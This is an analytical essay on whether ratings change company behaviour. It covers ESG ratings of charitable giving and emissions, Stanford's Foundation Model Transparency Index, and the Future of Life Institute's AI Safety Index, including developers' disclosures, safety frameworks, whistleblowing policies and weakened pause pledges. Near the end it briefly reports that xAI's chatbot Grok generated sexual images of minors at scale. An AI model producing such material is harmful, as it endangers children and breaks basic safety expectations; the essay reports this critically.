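In the early 1990s, some companies seem not to have wanted a better rating. KLD called a company generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profit to charity, and one of KLD's founders hoped that companies without the label would give more. *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (Lewis and Carlos, 2022) tested how companies responded, using a difference-in-differences comparison of labelled and unlabelled companies.

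The companies without the label did not respond. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies with the label cut their giving by about 25%, from just above 2% of profit to about 1.5%. The sample had 379 companies, and the cuts came immediately after the label, according to BYU Marriott (2022), the business school where both authors work.

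Lewis and Carlos think managers feared their investors. Most people in business at the time believed that a company existed to make money for its shareholders, so a favourable rating for generosity could look like proof that managers were giving away shareholders' money. Financial analysts and institutional investors did mark down companies with favourable ratings, but much more slowly than the companies cut their giving, so managers would have had to anticipate the reaction. The cuts were larger where the rating conflicted more obviously with shareholder value, which supports this account.

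An alternative explanation is mean reversion. KLD may have rated these companies in an unusually generous year, just as it may have rated polluters in an unusually bad one. Lewis and Carlos reply that the labelled companies had given more than the others for many years before the rating existed. This is a good answer, and better than the one Chatterji and Toffel could give with only two years of earlier emissions data. It would fail only if the long-standing gap had been unusually wide in the year KLD chose.

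Rising profits could also have reduced giving as a share of profit. If a company's profit grows by a third, the same $2 million donation falls from 2% of profit to 1.5%. But a general rise in profits should have lowered the share at unlabelled companies too, and they showed no clear change.

After the cuts, labelled companies gave about 1.5% on average, which was KLD's threshold. That average doesn't show whether managers wanted to lose the label or had learned how little they needed to give to keep it. The distribution of individual companies' giving could help distinguish the two. A cluster just above 1.5% would suggest that companies were managing the score, while a cluster just below would support Lewis and Carlos's explanation that they wanted to lose the label.

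In *The risk of being ranked*, Lewis and Carlos (2023) later compared companies that barely made a list of the 100 Best Corporate Citizens with companies that barely missed it. Those on the list lost 1.3% of their value on the day of the announcement, according to BYU Marriott's *Not making a top 100 corporate ranking is better than just making the cut*. St. Clair found a similar penalty at the bottom of the Fortune 500, which ranks companies by revenue. Perhaps investors compare companies near the bottom of a list with those above them, rather than objecting to good corporate citizenship.

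### Why emissions fell when other practices didn't

These results seem to clash with the fall in toxic emissions after poor KLD ratings, but the studies covered different times, ratings and outcomes.

| Study | Period | Rating | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Carlos | early 1990s | "generous" label from KLD | giving fell by about 25% |
| Chatterji and Toffel | 1999–2004 | first KLD rating, if poor | emissions and penalties fell |
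| Berg, Heeb and Kölbel | 2013–2020 | change in MSCI rating | governance scores moved; no environmental improvement |

The two studies differ most in the outcomes they measure. MSCI's environmental management score averages its view of how well a company handles several issues, so a company could halve a factory's solvent leaks without changing that average. Emissions may therefore have fallen even though MSCI's scores didn't respond, and MSCI might not have noticed the fall in emissions that Chatterji and Toffel found. The studies also sampled different companies. Chatterji and Toffel studied companies with operations regulated by the Environmental Protection Agency, and the effect came mainly from inefficient ones. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel averaged over listed companies of all kinds, many of which have little pollution to cut.

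A first rating may also be more informative than a later change. Managers who had never seen their company on a list of polluters could learn something from KLD, which listed specific problems as environmental concerns. A company that slips from BBB to BB at MSCI may only have been overtaken by its competitors, in which case the downgrade doesn't show its managers what to fix.

Managers may also have been trying to please shareholders. Charity costs shareholders money, and no inspector checks whether a company gives enough. Toxic waste can bring fines, and preventing it sometimes saves materials. A manager who cared only about shareholders might therefore cut donations after praise and, after criticism, cut waste that was cheap to prevent. Better governance would please shareholders too. This would explain all three results without assuming that managers became more or less ethical, but it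 is an after-the-fact explanation that none of the studies tested.

Attitudes have also changed. Lewis and Carlos told BYU Marriott that they did not expect to find the same fall in giving today, though companies might still avoid praise on contested subjects such as immigration.

Customers could matter more than any of these investors. The University of Geneva's *The Impact of Negative ESG News on Firms' Long-Term Performance* describes research by Derrien, Krüger, Landier and Yao, who found that analysts cut their profit forecasts after bad ESG news mainly because they expected lower sales. The research covers news about spills and scandals, which customers hear about, whereas few shoppers know a company's MSCI rating. Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022), discussed by Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, found that companies improved their environmental and social practices after negative coverage, and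 that the environmental effects were large.

### How to find out which audience matters

Researchers could start with rating changes unrelated to companies' conduct, such as Refinitiv's in 2020. Before looking at any results, they would sort companies by whether they depend on funds bound to that rating, lenders whose loans fall due within a year, or consumers who know the brand. They would then track toxic releases at each plant, including plants that change owners. If lenders drive improvement, releases should fall most at the companies about to refinance. However, these companies differ in other ways. For example, a company that needs a new loan soon may be too short of cash to buy a filter.

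An experiment would avoid this problem. A rater about to cover several hundred new companies could assess all of them and randomly decide who receives each result. For some companies, only the board would see the rating. For others, the rater would also send it to shareholders and lenders, to customers and the local press, or to regulators. For a final group, it would keep the ratings secret from everyone, including the boards, for three years. The rater would tell each board that received a rating who else had it, since managers can't respond to an audience they don't know about.

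If emissions fell as much when only the board saw the rating as when it was published, ratings would work mainly by informing managers, and publicity would add little. If emissions fell further only when lenders knew the rating, raters should write for lenders. The publishers of AI scorecards face the same choice of audience. Leaks would be the main practical problem, because a shareholder who saw a damning rating would have good reason to share it, and a board that expected a leak might act early.

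## Whether transparency scores make AI developers disclose more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores AI developers only on what they publish. This makes changes easier to track than with an ESG rating, because anyone can compare a company's answers from one edition to the next. Finding the cause of a change is harder, because the unscored developers make a poor comparison group.

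### How a developer earns a point

The 100 indicators fall into three domains, which follow a model from its raw materials to its users.

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (what goes into the model) | 34 | How much energy did training use? | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Did the developer test the model's risks before release and publish the results? | 13.8 |
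| Downstream (distribution and use) | 36 | How does the developer enforce its rules on use? | 17.8 |

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 had four weeks, with up to two more on request. Two members of the FMTI team then separately marked every answer. Wan and colleagues report that the two markers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company could then see and contest its marks. On average, companies corrected or added to 18.9 answers, and scores rose by 9.7 points. Without this stage, the 2025 average would have been about 31 instead of 41, so engaging with the scorers can raise a company's score a lot.

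Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which houses the index, publishes the answers and scores. One indicator covers how much energy the developer used to train its model. To earn the point, the developer must report the amount and explain the calculation. If another company holds the data, the developer can instead state what information it lacks and why.

In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM multiplies the hours its chips ran by the power each chip draws, and then by an allowance for the data centre's other needs, such as cooling:

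$$832{,}102 \text{ hours} \times 0.7 \text{ kW} \times 1.3 \approx 757{,}000 \text{ kWh}$$

IBM earned the point. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, wrote only that its cloud providers had sustainability and carbon offset programmes, and linked to Google's and Amazon's. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* gives this answer a zero because it contains neither an estimate nor an adequate reason for not having one. AI21 rents its computers, so it might have earned the point by stating what Google and Amazon hadn't told it.

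Outsiders can also check a detailed answer. IBM reports elsewhere that it trained this model on 768 chips over 120 days, but 832,102 chip-hours would take 768 chips only about 45 days of non-stop running. Perhaps the chips did other work in between, or one of the figures is wrong. The index awards the point for a clear answer, whether or not anyone has verified it.

### The gains of 2024

| Edition | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports | Average | Highest |
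|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | the FMTI team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | seven companies, and the FMTI team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

For the first edition, the team searched for information that companies had already published. For the second, it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports, which could include new information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. AI21, for example, revealed that training its Jurassic-2 model had used 570,000 to 760,000 kWh (Stanford CRFM, *AI21 Labs*, 2024). New information accounted for roughly half the points of AI21, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

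This is the best evidence that a scorecard can make AI developers disclose more. Companies disclosed the information in documents they wrote because the index team had asked for them. Some of it might have come out anyway, but few companies volunteer how much energy they use to train their models. Wan and colleagues add that some companies set up internal procedures for responding to the index, which should make the next report easier to write.

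The rise of 21 points still overstates the gain, because the index had added companies and some answers earned points for disclosing very little. AI21 got one point for naming PyTorch, a widely used free software package, as a tool it had worked with. It got another for saying that it selected data sources "based on available content" to create a model useful for professional work. Other answers were informative but earned nothing. AI21 revealed that its contracts barred it from publishing the protections for its data workers, though it could share them with customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. The scorers gave no point because the protections themselves stayed private.

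A developer can also earn a point for disclosing poor conduct. AI21 earned one on the index for stating in 2024 that it did not filter harmful material out of its training data. That is appropriate for a measure of transparency, but it would be a mistake to read the total as a safety score.

### Why the average fell in 2025

Most of the drop from 58 to 41 came from a change in which companies the index scored. Five companies from 2024 were missing in 2025, including the one that had scored 85. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports scores for the four newcomers of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The other nine companies appeared in both editions, so their scores make it possible to split the drop into steps.

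| Companies | Average | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 scored in 2024 | 58 | – |
| The nine scored in both years, in 2024 | about 55 | −3 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49 | −6 |
| All 13 scored in 2025 | 41 | −8 |

The first and last steps account for 11 of the 17 points and would have happened even if no company had changed what it disclosed. Only the middle step, about 6 points, covers companies whose answers can be compared.

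Two of those nine companies gained points, IBM (31) and Writer (16), and seven lost points. Wan and colleagues list six of the seven: Amazon (2), Anthropic (5), Google (6), OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37). These six lost an average of 15.5 points, but Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost. The seventh, AI21, lost fewer than 10.

#### Stricter questions

These losses reflect both reduced disclosure and stricter scoring. For 2025, the team introduced 55 new indicators and adapted 36 old ones. In earlier editions, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for.

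Some changes made points easier to get. For example, the team now asks about a developer's five largest data sources instead of all of them, because hardly any developers had answered the broader question. IBM and Writer also improved under the stricter rules.

A fairer comparison would use only the nine unchanged indicators and the nine companies scored in both years, which gives 81 pairs of scores. Wan and colleagues compare the wording of the companies' answers on these indicators but don't total the scores. A total would be easy to compute from the published reports, though nine indicators are too few to represent everything a company might disclose.

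#### Who writes the report

Of the companies the team approached, 74% agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One company said it was too busy. Another said this sort of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses.

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the FMTI team wrote averaged 25. One explanation is that a company can reveal things an outside researcher could not find, such as how many people work on each part of its model. The results by domain fit this explanation. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports scored, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones.

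Another explanation is that secretive companies refuse to write reports. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as its model weights or terms of use. Writing a report should not affect these indicators, yet the companies that wrote one still scored 4.6 out of 6, against 3.5 for the others. That is a gap of about 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole index, so a good part of the advantage probably comes from which companies agree to take part. I would not estimate how much, because every company satisfied two of the six indicators, so the groups could differ on only four.

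Mistral and Anthropic wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic lost only 5 points, perhaps because its staff worked closely with the scorers after seeing its first scores. Mistral lost many more. It may have lost some of those points for missing information that it would have supplied in a report.

### What companies stopped disclosing

Some of the fall in scores came from reduced disclosure. AI21 published an energy figure for Jurassic-2 in 2024 but none for its newer Jamba model in 2025. Stricter marking can't explain this loss, because an answer without a figure would have earned nothing under the 2024 rule either. In 2025, AI21 answered the questions on energy, carbon and water with a paragraph it had written a year earlier for a question on environmental effects other than carbon emissions. The paragraph had scored zero on that question, and reusing it lost AI21 all three points.

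OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. It also became vaguer about how it enforces its usage rules. In 2024 it described automated detection, human reviewers, warnings and bans, but in the document for its o3 model it mentioned little more than the model's ability to refuse to make some images. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the behaviours it wanted the model to avoid, but it published neither a technical report nor such a list for Llama 4.

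Other examples that Wan and colleagues give are less clear. They count AI21 as having stopped disclosing the size of its training data, but AI21 answered that question with the size of its model, which looks more like a misreading than a decision to hide something. Mistral lost a point because anyone could download the model it entered in 2024 but not the one it entered in 2025. That is a difference between two products as much as a change in how open Mistral is about either.

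Meta lost its point on the hardware indicator, which requires a count of chips, after it replaced the count (16,000) with the total hours its chips had run (7.38 million). But the hours are more useful to someone interested in energy. Multiplying them by the power of each chip, which Meta also gave, yields an estimate of about 5,200 megawatt-hours.

### Why the biggest developers score in the middle

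Five of the 13 companies scored in 2025 belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most advanced models. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, placing fourth through seventh and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no incentive to earn a high one.

The six companies that appeared in all three editions offer some support for the first half of that idea.

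| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |

The two lowest scorers of 2023 improved the most, as optimists about ratings would predict, and the two highest fell. This could be because companies only wanted to stay off the bottom, but mean reversion would produce the same pattern. The team also changed most of the questions, so a company that did well in 2023 because the old questions happened to suit it would probably have done worse on the new ones.

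Commercial pressures could also give big developers middling scores even if none of them considered the index. Publishers and authors are suing several developers over training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. A company facing a similar claim has good reason not to list its data sources for a few points. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points. But large companies have to write acceptable-use rules for their customers and lawyers anyway, and those rules also earn downstream points.

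This second explanation for the low upstream scores seems better to me, and it doesn't require the companies to coordinate. Forum members' marks also aren't unusually similar. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, matched on 88.

Big developers also openly refuse to disclose some information. On 27 indicators, Anthropic's entry states that the information is proprietary and withheld to protect the company's competitive advantage. Google argues that precise figures on computing could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. According to the theory of unraveling, outsiders should treat a refusal as a bad sign and penalize the company. Anthropic still had the highest score in the Forum, and nothing in the index suggests that it lost customers over those 27 answers.

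Customers may matter more to the companies at the top. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 and Amazon) averaged 68 points, while the other nine averaged 29. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's legal risk, so it has reason to ask what went into the model. IBM advertises its score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the next-best model, which suggests it thinks buyers care.

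IBM may also have less to lose by disclosing. It puts the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a competitor would learn little about building the most powerful systems from how IBM built it. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that probably took the most computing power to train. If so, the index gets less information from companies whose models pose a greater risk of catastrophe, even though outsiders would most like to know more about those models.

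### Does the index reward the wrong kind of openness?

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, criticized the first edition in the month it came out. They wrote partly for EleutherAI, a research group that releases open language models. They mainly objected that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product rather than whether it lets other researchers examine and reproduce a model.

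The critics' chief example was BLOOM-Z, an open model built by an international group of researchers. It lost points because its makers didn't report how many people it affected or which industries used it. They had no way of knowing, because anyone could download the model and use it in private. By the critics' count, releasing a model's weights and training data earned only 3 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model.

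The critics rescored BLOOM-Z and gave it 85, when no developer had scored above 54. They had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, so their score deserves some suspicion. But several of the mistakes they point to are easy to verify. For example, the index marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, but the paper on the model did disclose this.

The critics also called the index "a mostly pay-to-win game". Each of 82 indicators had been satisfied by at least one company, so a company could in principle score 82 by copying what others had done. They expected that large companies would hire people to write documents that addressed every indicator but told nobody anything useful, and that small companies and independent researchers could not afford to do the same.

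The start-ups AI21 and Writer both scored more than 20 points above Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2025, so the scores don't show big companies using their money to get the top places. There is more evidence for the worry about empty answers. In 2024 AI21 earned one point for stating that it did no data augmentation (adding altered or artificial examples to the training data) and another for describing data work in which outside organisations helped with the augmentation. AI21 may have used the word in two senses, but readers of both answers couldn't tell what it had done.

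IBM's 2025 report shows that writing to the template can also produce useful disclosures. Almost all its answers copy the format of the sample answers the team sent out, and many contain figures that no competitor published.

#### How the index responded

The critics quote two replies from the index's authors, and their answers are more persuasive than the replies. The first reply was that a developer earns points by stating that it doesn't store or sell user data. The critics thought it unfair to punish researchers for not denying things nobody had accused them of. The second was that a developer that releases its weights can score on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of the six although its weights were secret.

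The 2025 edition went much further towards meeting the objections. It covers only companies, so a project like BLOOM-Z is no longer scored against commercial services. Developers who rent computers may not know their energy use, as the critics had pointed out, and can now earn the point by explaining this. A test result counts as reproducible only if the developer publishes the code and prompts behind it. The team also reports the average change in scores after companies contested them, which the critics had asked for. Lambert himself reviewed the new indicators.

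The team kept the single total and the one-point questions, so the basic disagreement remains. DeepSeek releases its weights and scored 32, while Writer keeps its weights private and scored 72. A researcher who wants to study a model's internals would rank DeepSeek higher, but a business choosing a supplier or an official worried about energy use would probably learn more from Writer. Whether the index distorts transparency depends on which of these readers it is meant to serve, and a separate score for each would be more useful than one total.

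### When disclosure becomes law

Lawmakers can compel companies that ignore a scorecard to disclose more. The index team itself says the first edition influenced the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, but the people working on AI transparency law already had many of the same ideas. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was also one of 13 independent experts who wrote the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act.

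The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, the subject they have been most secretive about in every edition of the index. The FMTI team matched its 2025 indicators to the official template for that summary and expects scores to rise as a result. The latest edition on the index's website is from December 2025, before penalties under the Act were due to begin in August 2026.

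The law has had little visible effect on the scores so far. Companies that signed at least part of the code averaged 11 points more than those that did not, but the gap shrinks to 4 points when IBM is excluded. Wan and colleagues think the code came out too late to affect the 2025 results.

If the next edition shows more openness about training data, the law will be the obvious explanation. Researchers could test this by looking at indicators that the Act does not require developers to answer in public, such as what a model cost to build. If only the training data scores rose, the index could be credited only to the extent that it had shaped the law. If both sets of scores rose equally, something other than the legal duty would be contributing, possibly the index or pressure from customers.

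Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have developers share information privately rather than publicly. The non-profit, which brings together companies and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 organisations report the effects of their models after release. It rated progress on four practices, separately for the leading organisations and for the rest.

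| Practice | Leading organisations | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use models | significant | limited or moderate |
| Sharing research on effects on society | moderate | moderate |
| Reporting incidents and rule-breaking | moderate | limited |
| Sharing feedback from users | moderate | moderate |

The summary gives two different ratings for the rest of the field on the first practice, so its distinction between "limited" and "moderate" can't be very firm. Its finding of progress doesn't contradict the FMTI's lower scores, because most FMTI upstream questions concern how developers build a model, while Partnership on AI looks only at what happens afterwards. Even the FMTI praises Anthropic for publishing research on how people use its Claude models, although no company it scored gave detailed figures for total use.

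Developers also choose which effects to discuss. Partnership on AI found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and what it might do to jobs, but still doesn't know how often it causes harm. Developers had warned about the risks to entry-level workers but published no research on where they get their labour or on the abuse of workers. They reported cases of child sexual abuse material, but the extent of other misuse remained unknown. A developer could publish more every year and still omit what regulators most need to know.

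## Whether safety grades change what AI developers do

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times since December 2024. The index grades what developers do as well as what they make public, so a company that responded to it might become safer as well as more open. But over the same period developers faced new laws, lawsuits, campaigners and fiercer competition, and any of these could explain a change that looks like a response to a grade.

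### From evidence to a grade

For the July 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June and arranged it in a grading sheet for each of the six domains. The sheets list the facts about all nine companies under each of the 37 indicators, link to the sources, and highlight information from the companies' survey answers. The seven reviewers then gave letter grades on a fixed scale, so in principle all nine companies could earn an A or all nine could fail. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F.

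Meta, for example, got a D+ for governance and accountability. That domain has four indicators: the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy the public can read, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. To judge the policy's quality, the institute scored 29 items from 0 to 10, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the company watches for retaliation after a case closes. The table shows the average for each group of items.

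| Part of the whistleblowing policy | Items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Oversight of the system | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI | 4 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Average of the five groups | | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Reviewers' grade for governance | | B | C | C- | D+ |

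Meta's policy scored only one point below Anthropic's, but Meta's grade was five steps lower. When reviewers marked Meta down, they cited its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and each breach could cost her $50,000.

A checklist of policies would have missed the Wynn-Williams case. Reviewers would still read about the case even if Meta copied the best whistleblowing policy in the industry. But outsiders can't tell how much it affected Meta's grade, because the institute sets no weights and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

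### Four editions of grades

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
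| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Six companies appear in every edition. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63 in July 2026. Some of that rise may be real, but the indicators and reviewers also changed. The number of indicators went from 42 to 33, 35 and then 37, and only four reviewers served on all four panels.

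Small changes in score mean little. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points, which took it just below 2.3, the value of a C+. (The text of the 2026 report still gives it a C+.) To see how much chance could matter, suppose five reviewers grade each domain and their grades for a company typically differ from the average by 0.7 points, or about two steps. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty is about 0.7/√5 = 0.31 points for a domain average, 0.31/√6 = 0.13 for the overall score, which is the average of six domains, and 0.18 for the change between two editions. Meta's celebrated rise in 2026 was 0.22 points, only slightly more than that last figure.

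DeepSeek's fall of 0.55 points is too large for that, but there is little sign that DeepSeek changed much. In both December 2025 and July 2026 it had no published safety framework or whistleblower policy, and it answered neither survey. In 2026 the reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with so little on record. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. A company's grade can evidently change a lot because the panel interprets missing information differently, so the dates of particular decisions are better evidence of change than the grades.

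### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, what results would trigger action, and what it would then do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all six companies in the index's first edition pledged to publish one. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reported that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so by that December, and it gave the other three an F in that domain. Meta and xAI had published theirs by the end of 2025.

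xAI was already planning its framework, although it looks like a response to two failing grades. When the institute asked in its 2024 survey whether xAI specified in advance how much risk it would tolerate, the company replied that it would do so in its upcoming policy. The full list of companies is also evidence that the index was not the main cause.

| Company | Signed the Seoul pledge | First graded | Framework by July 2026 |
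|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | yes | December 2024 | yes, before the first edition |
| Meta, xAI | yes | December 2024 | yes, after the first edition |
| Z.ai | yes | December 2024 | no |
| DeepSeek | no | July 2025 | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | December 2025 | no |
| Mistral | yes | July 2026 | no |

Z.ai is the most telling case. It signed the pledge and received a poor grade in every edition. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute explicitly advised it to publish the framework it had promised, but it still has none. The five developers with frameworks are all American or belong to American companies, so they are the most exposed to American law.

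California passed a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to publish frameworks. The law came too late to explain xAI's first draft, which existed by July 2025, but it could well explain why all five developers had published or updated fuller versions by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute itself links those updates to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

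A more complete safety framework does not necessarily restrain the company that adopts it. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no one at the company has clearly defined authority to act on them.

### Whistleblowing policies

The institute's advice to publish whistleblowing policies is a cleaner test of the grades' influence, because the California law requires a company to have an anonymous channel for reporting concerns but not to post its whole policy online.

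OpenAI was the first developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The institute's press release for the second edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), lists the policy among the improvements that helped OpenAI overtake Google DeepMind after December 2024. But OpenAI had published the policy in October 2024 (Transformer, *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*), two months before any developer received a grade.

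The pressure had come from former employees and the press. According to The Information, it emerged in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff had to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned. That July, insiders complained that the company's confidentiality agreements seemed to require them to get permission before approaching a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to block such disclosures and published its policy a few months later.

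The index is more likely to have influenced Anthropic. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to match OpenAI by publishing its whistleblowing policy. By November, Anthropic had said in its survey answers that it planned to share more soon, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published the policy in December, the same month the index's third edition came out.

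However, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who want to report risks, was campaigning for the same thing over the same months. It launched its campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories. AIWI also helped the institute assess the quality of companies' policies, so the two sources of pressure weren't independent. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first developer to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That is fair in a strict legal sense, but California's new whistleblower protections, which Anthropic had publicly supported, were about to take effect.

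Whichever pressure mattered, it worked on only one of the four companies. The institute gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the same advice in July 2025, but a year later none of them had published full policies. One company, which AIWI declined to name, sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter.

Anthropic's document is also incomplete, because it covers breaches of the company's safety framework but leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. AIWI praised Anthropic's promise to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, but the institute's scorers gave the company zero on all five items about oversight of the system. Figures on how many people use the channel, and what happens to them afterwards, would be better evidence of conduct than the policy.

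### Answering the survey

Answering the index's survey is one behaviour that exists only because of the index. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantial answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. For the second edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Five of eight companies answered the third survey, and five of nine answered the fourth.

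Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the increase in participation shows that companies care. He may well have heard this from people inside these companies, but he also has an interest in believing it, and he gave no example of a decision that changed.

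The companies have not credited the index with any changes, at least in their statements to the press. After the December 2025 edition, The American Bazaar quoted an OpenAI spokesperson saying that the company shares its frameworks and research "to help advance industry standards". Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating on safety as its models improve. xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Mistral told Axios in 2026 that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

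Companies had only a small incentive to answer the survey. In the first edition, a company that ignored it lost one grade step in one of six domains, or about 0.06 points overall. The extra participation is more impressive in one way, because companies gave up staff time for almost no direct gain. But it also shows that answering takes little effort, and an answer can reveal bad practice without changing it, as when xAI's respondent answered the 2024 survey's question about internal audit with "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings".

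### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta answered the survey for the first time in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth. It also published a more detailed framework, ran more internal and external tests, and promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave. The Future of Life Institute had recommended several of these steps in December 2025, including answering the survey.

Meta's survey answers suggest that it was also responding to state legislation. The company said it was developing a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. That phrase appears word for word in the California law and in a similar Illinois bill. Reviewers also noticed a change of attitude after Meta reshuffled its leadership. But Meta ignored the institute's advice to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers,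 and kept enforcing the agreement against Wynn-Williams. The index may have helped persuade Meta to answer the survey, but the law better explains the reporting channel.

xAI went the other way. It failed to answer the survey for the first time, and its score fell by 0.52 points. Its silence can't account for most of that, given how little the survey counts, and the institute reused the company's earlier answers about whistleblowing. Reviewers pointed to larger problems, including gaps in xAI's testing and reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale.

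xAI's 2024 survey answers contained three promises that make it possible to check what happened later. The company said that a safety framework was coming, that it would write up whistleblower protections soon, and that it had begun interviewing for a safety team. It published the framework. By mid-2026 it still had no public whistleblower policy, and the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had therefore produced the document that earned it points in a whole domain, but apparently not the team that would have to apply it.

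Nobody outside xAI knows why it stopped answering. After three poor grades, a company may decide that further cooperation only gives critics more material. If so, harsh grades could reduce disclosure. Similarly, the share of developers willing to write a report for the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell after its demanding second edition.

### Weakened pledges to pause

Some developers had promised to stop training or releasing a model if it became too dangerous for their safeguards. This may be the most expensive promise in a safety framework to keep, because competitors can carry on. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned theirs. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax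 its requirements, also depending on what competitors do.

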